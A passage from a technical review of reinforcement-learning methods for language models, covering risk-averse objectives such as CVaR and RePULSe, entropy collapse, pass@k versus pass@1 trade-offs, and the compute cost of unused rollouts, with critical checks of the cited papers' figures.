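Surprisingly, average reward also rose. On movie reviews with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the average rose from 1.01 under ordinary RLHF to 1.24, while the tail score rose from −1.51 to −1.11. On web text with GPT-2, the average rose from 4.29 to 4.58. Each comparison is based on one training run, and the GPT-J runs covered only 70% of the training data. The gain on web text may be partly because toxic prompts make up 30% of the training set but 50% of the test set, so giving them extra weight brings training closer to the test.

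Another possible explanation is that RA-RLHF lets the model drift further from its starting point. An automatic controller adjusts the drift penalty to hold drift near a target, but in RA-RLHF it measures drift only on the kept completions, so drift on the others could be larger.

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a given text, rose slightly, from 44.3 to 47.4 on reviews with GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 with GPT-J. Lowering α from 40% to 20% on reviews raised average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Chaudhary and colleagues calculated perplexity on a fixed set of positive reviews, so it measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text rather than how fluent its own answers are. More direct signs of fluency are that the variety of words hardly changed and the model didn't resort to repeating a word such as "great".

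### One model for many risk levels

RA-RLHF needs a separate model for each α. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes α as an input, and replace the selection of low-scoring completions with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula from the background section, also called the variational form of CVaR:

CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − R, 0)] }.

For continuous rewards, this can be shown by differentiating the expression in braces with respect to η. The derivative is 1 − P(R ≤ η)/α, which is zero when a fraction α of rewards lies at or below η. The expression is concave in η, so it is largest at this point, the α-quantile q. The average shortfall E[max(q − R, 0)] equals α(q − CVaR), so the maximum value is q − (q − CVaR), which is CVaR.

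Any other η gives a value at or below the true CVaR, so a network that predicts η badly can make the objective underestimate the CVaR but never overestimate it.

The derivative also gives the training rule for η. A reward above η pushes it up with strength 1, and a reward below η pushes it down with strength 1/α − 1. At α = 10%, the downward push is nine times as strong, so the two balance when one reward in ten falls below η.

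For the policy, each rollout gets the weight η − (1/α) max(η − R, 0). Subtracting η as a baseline leaves zero for rollouts above the cutoff and (R − η)/α for those below, exactly as in the standard CVaR estimator. The difference is that η comes from the prompt and the risk level instead of from the sampled group. No rollout has to serve as the cutoff and lose its weight. For a fixed η, the gradient estimate is also unbiased for the expression in braces. (The drift penalty adds a small term, because R includes the penalty and so depends on the policy.)

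Liu and colleagues draw 8 prompts per step and sample 32 answers to each, so their tail consists of the worst answers to each prompt. At α = 10%, about three answers per prompt fall below an accurate cutoff. They prove an upper bound on the gradient's mean squared error that grows as 1/α². With B prompts and N answers to each, one term of the bound is proportional to 1/(BN) and another to 1/B. For the policy gradient, the second term is 32 times the first in their set-up, so sampling more answers to the same 8 prompts would barely tighten the bound.

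To make the model respond to the risk level α, the method adds five small sets of weight changes to the model's attention layers, and a tiny network mixes them according to α. Training uses risk levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the main tests use the levels in between. For each test prompt, the model writes 64 answers, and the score is the average over the worst fraction α of them.

Liu and colleagues first compared the two ways of optimising CVaR using a separate model for each risk level. The variational method beat RA-RLHF in most cases. But they ran RA-RLHF with its published default settings, which select across prompts, and scored both methods on the tail within each prompt. The advantage could come from training on the same tail used for scoring, from the correct baseline, or from the learned cutoff. Testing a version of RA-RLHF that selects the worst of 32 answers to each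 prompt would help separate these explanations.

The shared model scored slightly below the separately trained ones. On a test of harmful requests with Pythia-70M, it scored 8.54 at α = 20%, compared with 8.58 for an RA-RLHF model trained at that level. In comparisons judged by a language model on this test, the separately trained RA-RLHF models won 52% to 56% of the time. The shared model replaces several separate ones, but each update takes 8% longer than in RA-RLHF on the 70-million-parameter model and 25% longer on one with 2.8 billion.

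Training at the wrong risk level lowered scores much more. An RA-RLHF model trained at α = 90%, close to average reward, scored only 5.57 on the worst 20% of answers. The model trained at α = 10% also did better on the worst 80%, scoring 9.14 compared with 8.74. Training at 10% therefore had no disadvantage at the higher risk level on this test, so there was little reason to want an adjustable α. The sentiment test showed a trade-off, with the model trained at 10% scoring 0.79 and the other 0.89.

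Two of the sentiment scores are inconsistent, though. For the 70-million-parameter model trained at α = 90%, Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.69 over the worst 39 of 64 answers and 0.89 over the worst 52. The 13 answers in between would have to average 1.49, but each score is a probability and can't exceed 1.

The results for the two Pythia models are also suspiciously similar. Across the untrained, prompted and fixed-risk versions, all 28 scores on harmful requests are exactly 0.05 higher for the larger model, and all 28 sentiment scores are exactly 0.01 higher. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such constant differences. Unless there is an explanation, the larger model's results don't independently confirm the smaller model's, and gaps of a few hundredths between methods mean little.

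### Sampling bad answers on purpose

Both of these methods rely on the policy itself to produce bad answers. Zhao and colleagues' *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* introduces RePULSe, which instead trains a second model, the proposal, to produce them. At each step, the policy gets an ordinary average-reward update from its own answers and a second update from the proposal's answers that lowers their probability under the policy.

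The proposal aims at a target distribution proportional to π(y|x) exp(−βR), which favours answers that score badly but that the policy might still give. If the trainer could sample from this target exactly, the full update would be

∇E[R] − λ ∇log E[exp(−βR)],

where λ sets the strength of the second part. Apart from a constant factor, that part is the gradient of the entropic objective with a negative β. RePULSe thus combines average reward with a smooth lower-tail objective, and changes where the samples for the second part come from.

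The logarithm removes the slowdown in the one-weight model. The second part pushes the weight down by λ times the bad answer's share of the target, minus p. While that share is close to 1, the push is nearly constant, and p falls by a constant factor per step instead of ever more slowly. The push fades only once the bad answer is too unlikely to dominate the target.

The proposal never matches the target exactly, so the trainer corrects for the mismatch with importance weights. Each sampled answer gets a weight of π(y|x) exp(−βR) divided by its probability under the proposal. The trainer then divides all the weights by their sum, because the target's normalising constant is unknown. This division makes the estimate biased for any finite number of samples.

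Suppose a policy gives a bad answer with probability 0.1%, the bad answer scores 10/β lower than the good one, and the proposal samples each answer half the time. The bad answer makes up 96% of the target distribution. With one sample, the normalised weight is always 1, so the estimated share averages 50%. With four samples, it averages 89%. If the trainer drew the four samples from the policy instead, the average would be about 0.4%, because the bad answer would almost never appear.

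The weights can also be noisy. If the policy gives some kind of bad answer fairly often but the proposal rarely produces it, that kind of answer would appear rarely in the samples and with a very large weight. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the proposal with a loss that penalises it for missing parts of the target, rather than one that would let it produce only one kind of failure.

Their first experiment used a small model, DistilGPT2, with the prompt "This man is a" and answers of at most two tokens. Because the answers were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a list of swear words and other bad tokens exactly. Under ordinary REINFORCE and PPO, this probability dropped quickly and then hardly moved. Under RePULSe it kept falling to a much lower level, while the average reward was nearly the same for all methods. The one-weight model predicts this pattern.

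They then trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts, with answers of up to 20 and 100 tokens. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold near the bottom of the range. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so they gave it half as many policy updates to keep the total number of samples the same for every method.

The experiments measured each method's average return, which includes the drift penalty, and its share of bad answers. On the smaller model, RePULSe offered a better trade-off between them when the share of bad answers was low, but not clearly when it was higher. On the larger model, it improved the best available trade-offs more generally. An alternative that put an exponential penalty on low rewards but sampled only from the policy did worse, as did a version of RePULSe that used the policy as its own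 proposal. These comparisons suggest that the source of the samples matters as well as the emphasis on low rewards.

RePULSe also appeared to make the models harder to attack. An automated attack added ten optimised tokens to a harmful prompt and counted as successful if any of 1,000 answers was bad. It succeeded less often against models trained with RePULSe, but the test had only ten prompts.

The fixed sampling budget suited RePULSe because the policies were already close to convergence. Zhao and colleagues had chosen strong drift penalties to make training converge quickly. With weaker penalties, RePULSe fell far behind methods that had made twice as many policy updates. With equal numbers of updates, it could still beat them, but it used about twice as many samples. The proposal model is also trained to give harmful answers, so a capable one would be dangerous if someone stole it.

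### Small models and failures that aren't rare

None of these three lines of work reports gradient variance. Chaudhary and colleagues plot rewards and returns during training, Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error, and Zhao and colleagues measure returns, bad answers and successful attacks. Less noisy gradients could explain better final scores, but so could a changed objective, more drift or more training on hostile prompts.

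The models are small. Most of the RA-RLHF results come from GPT-2, and the largest RePULSe experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only on harmful requests. With fixed risk levels from 10% to 50%, all 12 of its scores are exactly 0.11 above the corresponding scores for Pythia-70M, so the same doubt applies to these results.

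The failures weren't very rare either. RA-RLHF used final risk levels of 20% and 40%, and the lowest level in the risk-conditioned training was 10%. The RePULSe evaluations could detect rarer failures because they sampled 50,000 answers from each trained copy of the smaller model and 10,000 from each copy of the larger one. But even a 50,000-answer evaluation would have only about a 5% chance of including a failure with a probability of one in a million.

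Models that rarely fail may also be harder to improve this way. Zhao and colleagues expect the proposal to learn less in such cases because its early samples would contain few failures. They leave better ways of searching for failures to future work.

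## Entropy collapse and the loss of single-answer accuracy

Training on rewards tends to make a model's answers more alike. Researchers track this through the policy's entropy, the average of −log π over complete answers or, in most training logs, over possible next tokens. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in entropy towards zero, usually early in training. The rollouts for a prompt are then nearly identical, so most groups have zero reward variance and the model has little to learn from. Researchers disagree about which tail objectives speed up the collapse and which slow it down.

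### Why entropy falls

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the fall to a covariance. Suppose each answer has its own logit, the number that a softmax function turns into a probability. Raising one logit by a small amount δ changes the entropy H by −δ π(y)(log π(y) + H). This is negative for answers that are more probable than usual and positive for rare ones. If a training step raises every logit by η times the answer's advantage A, the changes add up to

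change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π(y|x), A(y)).

Entropy therefore falls when high-advantage answers are already probable, and rises when they are rare.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the covariance on one prompt is

p(1 − p) (L⁺ − L⁻) (A⁺ − A⁻),

where L⁺ and L⁻ are the average log-probabilities of correct and wrong answers. The objective affects only the last factor, the gap between the two advantages. So pass@k can't reverse the direction in which entropy moves on a prompt, but it can change how much each prompt counts. The table gives the change in entropy per unit of η for two prompts.

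| Prompt | Average reward | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer at 60%, four wrong answers at 10% each | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| Correct answer at 10%, one wrong answer at 60%, three at 10% each | +0.11 | +0.31 |
| Sum | −0.32 | +0.20 |

Average-reward training lowers the total entropy here, while pass@4 training raises it because it puts most of its weight on the hard prompt. The rise is temporary, because once the correct answer to the hard prompt becomes the most probable one, further training lowers entropy on that prompt too.

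The formula predicts entropy changes in real training runs well. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes with six objectives and compared the predictions of the formula's token-level version with the actual entropy change between checkpoints. The formula predicted the direction of the change correctly in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains the steady decline in entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that entropy-lowering updates consistently outweigh entropy-raising ones under GRPO.

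It is less clear how much a fall in entropy matters. Cui and colleagues fitted accuracy with the curve R = −a exp(H) + b, which implies that accuracy rises only as entropy falls, reaching a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. But Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, ending above that of a run without the bonus. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports experiments with different clipping limits, in which accuracy was lower both when entropy collapsed and when it grew out of control.

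Restricting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance can raise accuracy. According to the documentation of the training library verl (*Recipe*, 2025), which summarizes work by Cui and colleagues, one such method, KL-Cov, raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% on a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% on a 32-billion-parameter model. In Yu, Li and Wu's tests, KL-Cov had the best average on their 7-billion-parameter model but did worse than GRPO on the 3-billion-parameter one. They trained each combination of method and model only once.

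Yu, Li and Wu also found higher token entropy in wrong answers than in correct ones in all 12 comparisons they show. An objective that preserves entropy may therefore preserve uncertainty in wrong answers without increasing the variety of correct ones. They measured this variety more directly by counting distinct correct solution strategies. Every trained model they could score had lost between 0.1% and 16% of its strategies, and models that kept more of them tended to have a higher pass@64.

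### RiskPO's bundles and quantiles

Ren and colleagues argue that average-reward training collapses because it keeps reinforcing what the model already does with confidence. The objective of their method, RiskPO, is called mixed value at risk. It gives a weight of 1.5 to rewards in the lowest 20%, 1 to those between the 20% and 80% quantiles, and 0 to the top 20%.

These ranges would mean little for a single right-or-wrong reward, so RiskPO scores five questions together. It samples ten answers to each question, shuffles them and divides them into ten bundles, each with one answer to every question. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers, and its five answers share one advantage.

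The cutoffs come from running estimates. After each step, RiskPO updates its estimate q of the α-quantile by

q ← q + γ (α − share of bundles scoring below q),

where γ is a small step size. This is the usual rule for learning a quantile. The estimate draws on many earlier steps instead of ten bundles, although it lags behind when the policy changes quickly.

When the model answers 55% of questions correctly, the two quantiles for random bundles are 2 and 4, and the advantages are as shown below. The last column applies the same gradient formula to a risk-seeking version that Ren and colleagues also tested, which puts the extra weight on the top 20% and ignores the bottom 20%.

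| Bundle score | RiskPO advantage | Gain from one more correct answer | Same gain, risk-seeking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | – | – |

Starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, RiskPO reached an average pass@1 of 46.65% on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO reached 40.41%, and DAPO, a GRPO variant that loosens clipping and filters out zero-variance groups, reached 43.87%. Two of the benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each. RiskPO solved three more of these 60 problems than DAPO, and those three account for 60% of its lead over DAPO in the six-benchmark average. RiskPO was also ahead of GRPO in learning curves that average many answers per AIME problem, so sampling luck is a less likely explanation for that gap.

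The differences are small on easier tasks. RiskPO scored 56.2% on MATH, against 55.2% for DAPO and 54.3% for GRPO, and it tied with DAPO on GSM8K at 80.3%. The next table shows how RiskPO's average on these two benchmarks depends on bundle size. GRPO averaged 66.55% and DAPO 67.75%.

| Questions per bundle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 65.80% | 67.20% | 67.65% | 68.05% | 68.25% | 67.85% | 67.00% | 66.65% |

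With one question per bundle, the quantiles are normally 0 and 1, so a wrong answer gets −1 and a correct one gets 0. This is average-reward training with a constant baseline of 1, and it did worse than GRPO. Ren and colleagues attribute the decline beyond five questions to dilution, because more answers then share one advantage. For any one of five equally hard questions, the other four supply 80% of the variance in the score, all of which is noise for that question. With ten questions, the share is 90%.

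Changing the other settings also lowered the average. Moving either quantile level gave between 66.90% and 67.75%, and removing the extra weight on the lowest 20% gave 67.20%. These differences are about one point, and Ren and colleagues report no measure of variation between training runs. The settings they adopted are also the ones that scored best on these same benchmarks.

The main evidence against upper-tail objectives is the risk-seeking ablation of RiskPO. Entropy fell sharply in the risk-seeking version, whereas under RiskPO it fell at first and then stayed near 0.2. The risk-seeking version led on MATH for the first 50 steps, but after that it improved only from 52% to 54%, while RiskPO improved from 52% to 56%.

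### Easy questions and rare answers

Other upper-tail objectives have preserved variety. Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem on five benchmarks and found more distinct final answers after risk-seeking training than after GRPO. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k as the reward. Entropy held steady, whereas it fell under ordinary training, and pass@k improved without a drop in pass@1. OrderGrad's top-two-of-four objective raised pass@256 well above GRPO's on one model, and TailRL found faster programs while GRPO converged on copying the original program.

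The conflict may come from the difference between tails across prompts and tails within a prompt. Ren and colleagues assume in their theory that a model is most confident at the two ends of the reward distribution. To check this, they sampled 16 answers per question and ranked the questions by average reward. The top of their ranking therefore consists of easy questions, whereas best-of-k emphasises rare good answers to a single question. If RiskPO and best-of-k both favour hard questions, as the background section suggested, both shift training toward questions where the covariance is small or negative. In that case, the risk-seeking ablation tested something that best-of-k doesn't do.

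That is an inference that none of these papers tests. RiskPO's bundling also poses a problem for it. If a hard question and an easy one are each bundled with the same four companions, and the model answers two of those companions correctly, a correct answer to either question raises the bundle's score from 2 to 3. A question's weight therefore depends on its companions, not on its own difficulty. If the trainer draws companions at random, hard and easy questions have the same expected weight.

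Random bundling averages out differences in difficulty between prompts, even though RiskPO aims at the tail across prompts. Each answer in a random bundle is correct with a probability equal to the model's average success rate, so the bundle's score follows a binomial distribution that depends only on that rate. With accurate cutoffs, the expected gradients of RiskPO and its risk-seeking version are therefore both multiples of the average-reward gradient. At a success rate of 55%, the multiple is 1.03 for RiskPO and 0.80 for the risk-seeking version.

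Ren and colleagues' proof that RiskPO lowers the covariance doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes a single answer with a continuous reward, while RiskPO uses bundles of right-or-wrong answers. In their training curves, GRPO and RiskPO had almost the same average reward, yet RiskPO scored clearly higher on the lower-tail measures. For large samples of random bundles, equal averages would imply equal tails, so either the curves measure the tail in another way or the bundles aren't random. If the bundles are random, the entropy results need a different explanation, such as noise, lagging cutoffs or RiskPO's clipping of whole answers instead of single tokens.

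One way to decide between these explanations would be to train both versions of the objective twice, once with random bundles and once with bundles of equally difficult questions. With equal difficulty and cutoffs of 2 and 4, RiskPO would give a weight of 1.47 to a question that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.35 to one that it solves 90% of the time. The risk-seeking version would favour the easy question. If difficulty drives entropy, sorting the questions should considerably widen the entropy gap between the two versions, and an unchanged gap would mean that something else is the cause. All four runs would need the same clipping and overall update size, and the trainer would have to record entropy separately for easy and hard questions.

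### When hard prompts lower pass@1

Favouring hard prompts can preserve variety and still make single answers worse. Barakat and colleagues explain how, starting from the fact that pass@k and pass@1 never conflict on any one prompt. For each prompt x they define an agreement score a(x), the inner product of that prompt's pass@1 gradient with the average pass@1 gradient over all prompts. A negative score means that improving this prompt lowers average accuracy. If w(x) is the pass@k weight, then

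⟨∇pass@k, ∇pass@1⟩ = E[w(x) a(x)] = E[w] ‖∇pass@1‖² + Cov(w, a).

The first term on the right is never negative, so the two objectives conflict only when prompts with large weights have such low agreement scores that the negative covariance outweighs the first term. When they conflict, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k and lowers pass@1.

Prompts A and B from the background section, which the model solves 90% and 10% of the time, meet this condition. Their gradients of −0.3 and +0.1 average −0.1, so the agreement scores are 0.03 for A and −0.01 for B. The objectives conflict when B's weight is more than three times A's. Under pass@k, B's weight is 9^(k−1) times A's, so the objectives already conflict at k = 2.

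Barakat and colleagues prove that such a threshold in k exists whenever the strongly interfering prompts are all harder than the rest. They acknowledge that this condition may not hold in practice. If the interfering prompts are easy, pass@k gives them less weight and the conflict shrinks. No value of k produces a conflict if there is no negative interference between prompts.

Barakat and colleagues first measured agreement scores on MATH problems with two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, using gradients for the final hidden layer only. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they kept 86 problems that it solved less than 10% of the time and 464 that it solved more than 85% of the time. The average agreement was positive with equal weights but negative with pass@k weights, and the pass@k average stayed negative with other difficulty cutoffs. However, leaving out problems of medium difficulty makes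 a conflict easier to find, and they call these measurements stress tests.

On programming problems, pairs of prompts with opposing gradients made up 5.6% of all pairs for a Qwen model on HumanEval and 23.3% for a Llama model on 60 problems from MBPP. Interference is therefore common enough to matter, but it isn't confined to hard prompts. In the five most strongly opposed pairs on HumanEval, the model solved every problem more than two-thirds of the time. Pass@k with a large k gives such problems little weight, so these pairs can't explain much of a loss in pass@1.

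A training experiment provides better evidence. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 in five independent runs of 2,000 problems each, and tested it on 500 other problems with 32 answers per problem. The table gives averages over the runs. The last column is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine between gradients |
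|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Compared with the untrained model, pass@1 fell by 2.4 percentage points and pass@8 rose by 1.65, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.5 points. The cosine turned negative early and stayed negative while pass@1 declined, as the theory predicts. Because the baseline is untrained, some of the decline could come from parts of the training set-up other than the pass@8 objective. A parallel set of runs on average reward would separate the two effects.

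### Telling conflict from noise

Sampling more rollouts reduces the damage from gradient variance but doesn't remove prompt interference, which is a property of the expected gradients. When prompts interfere, more rollouts only make the trainer follow the harmful direction more accurately.

Noise is unlikely to explain the negative cosines. Barakat and colleagues estimated both gradients from the same answers, so sampling errors enter both with the same sign and should push the measured cosine upwards. The true conflict may therefore be somewhat stronger than the table shows.

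Noise can still lower pass@1 during pass@k training. The pass@8 objective gives a prompt with a 90% success rate a weight of less than one millionth. If noisy updates from hard prompts happen to make the model worse at that prompt, the objective does almost nothing to correct this until the success rate has dropped substantially.

Noise also lowers entropy. Suppose two equally good answers each have a probability of 50%, and a noisy update moves the split to 60–40, with either answer equally likely to gain. Each answer's expected probability is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673. These losses can add up over many steps. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes entropy collapse in long training runs to variance accumulating in this way.

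This may account for the poor results that Jiang and colleagues obtained with PKPO, the pass@k method whose advantages are never negative. They report a rapid entropy collapse and blame the missing negative advantages. But a constant added to all advantages doesn't change the covariance, so to first order only the noise it adds should affect entropy. Their results on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over six benchmarks, allow a rough separation of the two effects:

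| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.4% | 37.5% |
| Pass@k, Chen and colleagues' version | 20.9% | 41.2% |
| Pass@k, Mahdavi and colleagues' version | 20.4% | 42.3% |
| PKPO | 16.7% | 36.6% |

All three pass@k methods give more weight to hard prompts. Compared with GRPO, two of them lost at most one point of pass@1 and gained about four points or more of pass@32. PKPO lost 4.7 points of pass@1 and did not improve pass@32. The emphasis on hard prompts therefore probably explains about a point of PKPO's loss, and its noisier updates could explain much of the rest. This split is approximate because the three methods weight prompts differently. PKPO did better in Takashiro and colleagues' experiments, where it beat GRPO on pass@256.

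Chen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of noise. With 32 rollouts per prompt, they compared dividing the rollouts into separate groups of k with drawing 32 overlapping groups at random. Both versions optimise pass@k, but the overlapping groups gave a less noisy estimate and better results. A similar experiment could test for interference between prompts by repeating Barakat and colleagues' pass@8 training with four times as many rollouts per prompt. The 2.4-point loss of pass@1 should shrink if it came from noise and remain if it came from interference.

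## What unused rollouts cost in compute

Using four times as many rollouts, as in the experiment just proposed, makes a training step roughly four times as long. Most of that time is spent generating answers, because the model writes an answer one token at a time, whereas the training pass processes all the tokens of a finished answer at once. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed GRPO on mathematics problems and found that generation took 104 of the 122 seconds in a step. The share can be even higher when the model acts as an agent over many turns. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) report a share of about 95%.

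Once the model has generated a rollout, skipping its training pass saves little time. A CVaR objective with α = 5% gives weight to at most one rollout in twenty. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, skipping the training pass for the other 95% would save at most 17 of the 122 seconds.

### Zero-variance groups and dynamic sampling

In a group-relative method, a zero-variance group, where every answer gets the same reward, provides no learning signal. If each answer is correct with probability p, the answers in a group of N are all correct or all wrong with probability p^N + (1 − p)^N. For N = 8, this probability is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01.

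Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem. The share of answers in zero-variance groups rose from about 60% to over 80% during training. Zhai and Wang found that about 40% of groups had zero variance on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

Empty groups also shrink the update, because the trainer usually averages the gradient over all rollouts in the batch. When Zhai and Wang reduced the share of rollouts with zero advantage from about 40% to 28%, the gradient norm grew by a factor of 1.16. We would expect a factor of 1.2 from the increase in useful rollouts from about 60% to 72%.

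DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards empty groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. If a share z of groups is empty, DAPO must generate an average of 1/(1 − z) groups for each usable one, which is 2.5 at z = 60% and 5 at z = 80%. In Zhao and colleagues' timings, generation took 192 seconds per step with DAPO and 104 with GRPO.

A trainer could instead stay with one prompt until it has produced both a success and a failure. The first answer is correct with probability p, and the trainer then waits 1/(1 − p) further answers on average for a failure. Otherwise it waits 1/p answers for a success. The expected total is

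1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

The table compares this with sampling whole groups of eight until one contains both outcomes.

| Probability of a correct answer | Answers until both outcomes appear | Answers per mixed group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 8 |
| 10% | 10 | 14 |
| 1% | 100 | 104 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,004 |

The compute figures in the first column are the same for p and 1 − p, so finding a rare failure takes as much compute as finding an equally rare success.

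Xu and Ding use this formula to describe DAPO, but *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that oversamples prompts and keeps the mixed groups. Replacing an empty group with a mixed group from another prompt makes the average gradient larger but leaves its direction about the same, since the discarded groups contributed nothing. Resampling the same prompt until a group of eight is mixed would change the objective, because it would multiply the weight of a prompt with p = 0.01 by 13.

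### What a tail objective adds

All of these losses occur in average-reward training too. A tail objective adds groups whose rewards differ but which produce no gradient because of a cutoff or a tie for the best reward. Under Tang and colleagues' best-minus-second-best rule with k = 8, only one group in 32 is usable when the model solves a prompt half the time. Getting one usable group therefore takes 256 rollouts on average, compared with about 8 for average reward. DAPO's filter would keep nearly all of the other 31 groups because it checks only whether the rewards differ. For a tail objective, it should check whether any advantage differs from zero.

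Upper-tail objectives put most of their weight on hard prompts, where each success takes many rollouts. The usual best-of-k estimators also need at least k rollouts per prompt, so training for a user who will sample 128 answers requires groups of at least 128 rollouts. The right objective can save some of this compute. For example, TailRL with 16 rollouts per image beat GRPO with 1,024.

### Finding mixed groups more cheaply

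Zhao and colleagues try to avoid empty groups by predicting which prompts will produce them. A small text encoder estimates the share of answers the model will get right on each prompt. It learns from the rewards that training already produces. After 100 warm-up steps, the trainer samples answers only for prompts with a predicted success rate between 20% and 80%.

Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Mixed Groups*, instead estimate each prompt's success rate from its own past successes and failures. They then favour prompts whose estimated rates are close to those that have recently produced mixed groups. Their estimate is 5.6% after eight failures and 2.9% after sixteen, whereas the observed rate is zero in both cases.

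Zhang and colleagues sample in stages. They draw a few answers to each prompt and continue only if none is correct, up to a total of eight. If all eight are wrong, they replace one with a correct answer from an earlier step, when they have one. In their best version, they use the old answer only to calculate the advantages. The seven remaining wrong answers then each get an advantage of −1/8 before normalisation, instead of zero, but the update still doesn't train on a correct answer. Training on the old answer directly, with importance weights for the change in policy, lowered average accuracy from 43.1% to 41.8%.

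All three groups compared their methods with GRPO and dynamic sampling. In the first and third rows below, the dynamic-sampling figures are for full DAPO, which also makes other changes. The benchmarks differ between rows.

| Method | Cost relative to GRPO | Cost of dynamic sampling relative to GRPO | Accuracy of GRPO | Accuracy of dynamic sampling | Accuracy of new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
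| Predicting from the text (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.0 (GPU-hours) | 1.7 | 37.9% | 39.8% | 39.4% |
| Predicting from past results (Duncun and colleagues) | 1.14 (rollouts) | 1.6 | 45.2% | 46.2% | 48.6% |
| Stages and reuse (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.71 (rollouts) | 3.0 | 42.2% | 42.9% | 43.1% |

Dynamic sampling raised accuracy by one or two points over GRPO but used 1.6 to 3 times the compute. When Zhao and colleagues kept DAPO's other changes but replaced its sampling with their predictor, accuracy reached 40.3% with the same compute as GRPO. DAPO's accuracy in that test therefore didn't depend on dynamic sampling.

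Counting rollouts can overstate the time saved. Zhang and colleagues generated 4.2 times fewer answers than DAPO, but generation time per step was only 2.5 times shorter (about 200 seconds instead of 500), likely because each stage has to wait for its longest answer.

These methods suit average-reward training, but some would work against a tail objective. A within-prompt CVaR at α = 20% has a gradient only on prompts that the model solves more than 80% of the time, and Zhao and colleagues' 20–80% band removes those prompts. For pass@k, the band removes the hard prompts that should get the most weight. Stopping at the first success can miss rare failures on easy prompts. A safety version would have to keep sampling until it found a bad answer, and store old failures instead of old successes.

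Xu and Ding sample one answer per prompt instead of a group, and take the baseline from a running estimate of that prompt's success rate. With the same number of answers per step as GRPO, single-answer accuracy was about equal, at 56.0% and 55.7%, but the accuracy of a majority vote among 32 answers was higher than GRPO's, at 63.8% compared with 60.4%. With right-or-wrong rewards, the running estimate could also supply the pass@k weight, so pass@k might not need groups either. Xu and Ding don't test this, and successes on hard prompts would still be as rare as before.

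Without groups, the trainer also doesn't have to wait for each group's slowest rollout. In a simulation of agent tasks, Xu and Ding started 48 rollouts and kept the first 24 to finish, which took 112 seconds instead of 486. This method favours short episodes, which could harm a lower-tail objective because it would tend to discard failures that are slow, such as an agent stuck in a loop.

### Stopping rollouts early

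An agent's episode takes many steps, so the trainer can stop it early. Zhai and Wang run eight episodes of a task for ten steps and compare their action sequences. If the average edit distance between the sequences is below 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, they stop all eight episodes and drop the group.

They first checked this rule on 100 recorded groups, of which 39 had zero variance. It would have stopped 21 groups, including 17 of the 39 with zero variance, and saved 14% of the steps. In full training with Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four seeds, the rule reduced total time by 10.7%. Success on 50 held-out tasks rose by 2.5 percentage points.

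The four groups stopped by mistake had similar openings but different outcomes. Average-reward training can tolerate losing a few such groups, but a tail objective may depend on them, because one episode that ends badly after the same start as seven good ones is the kind of rare failure it targets.

### Training on part of a group

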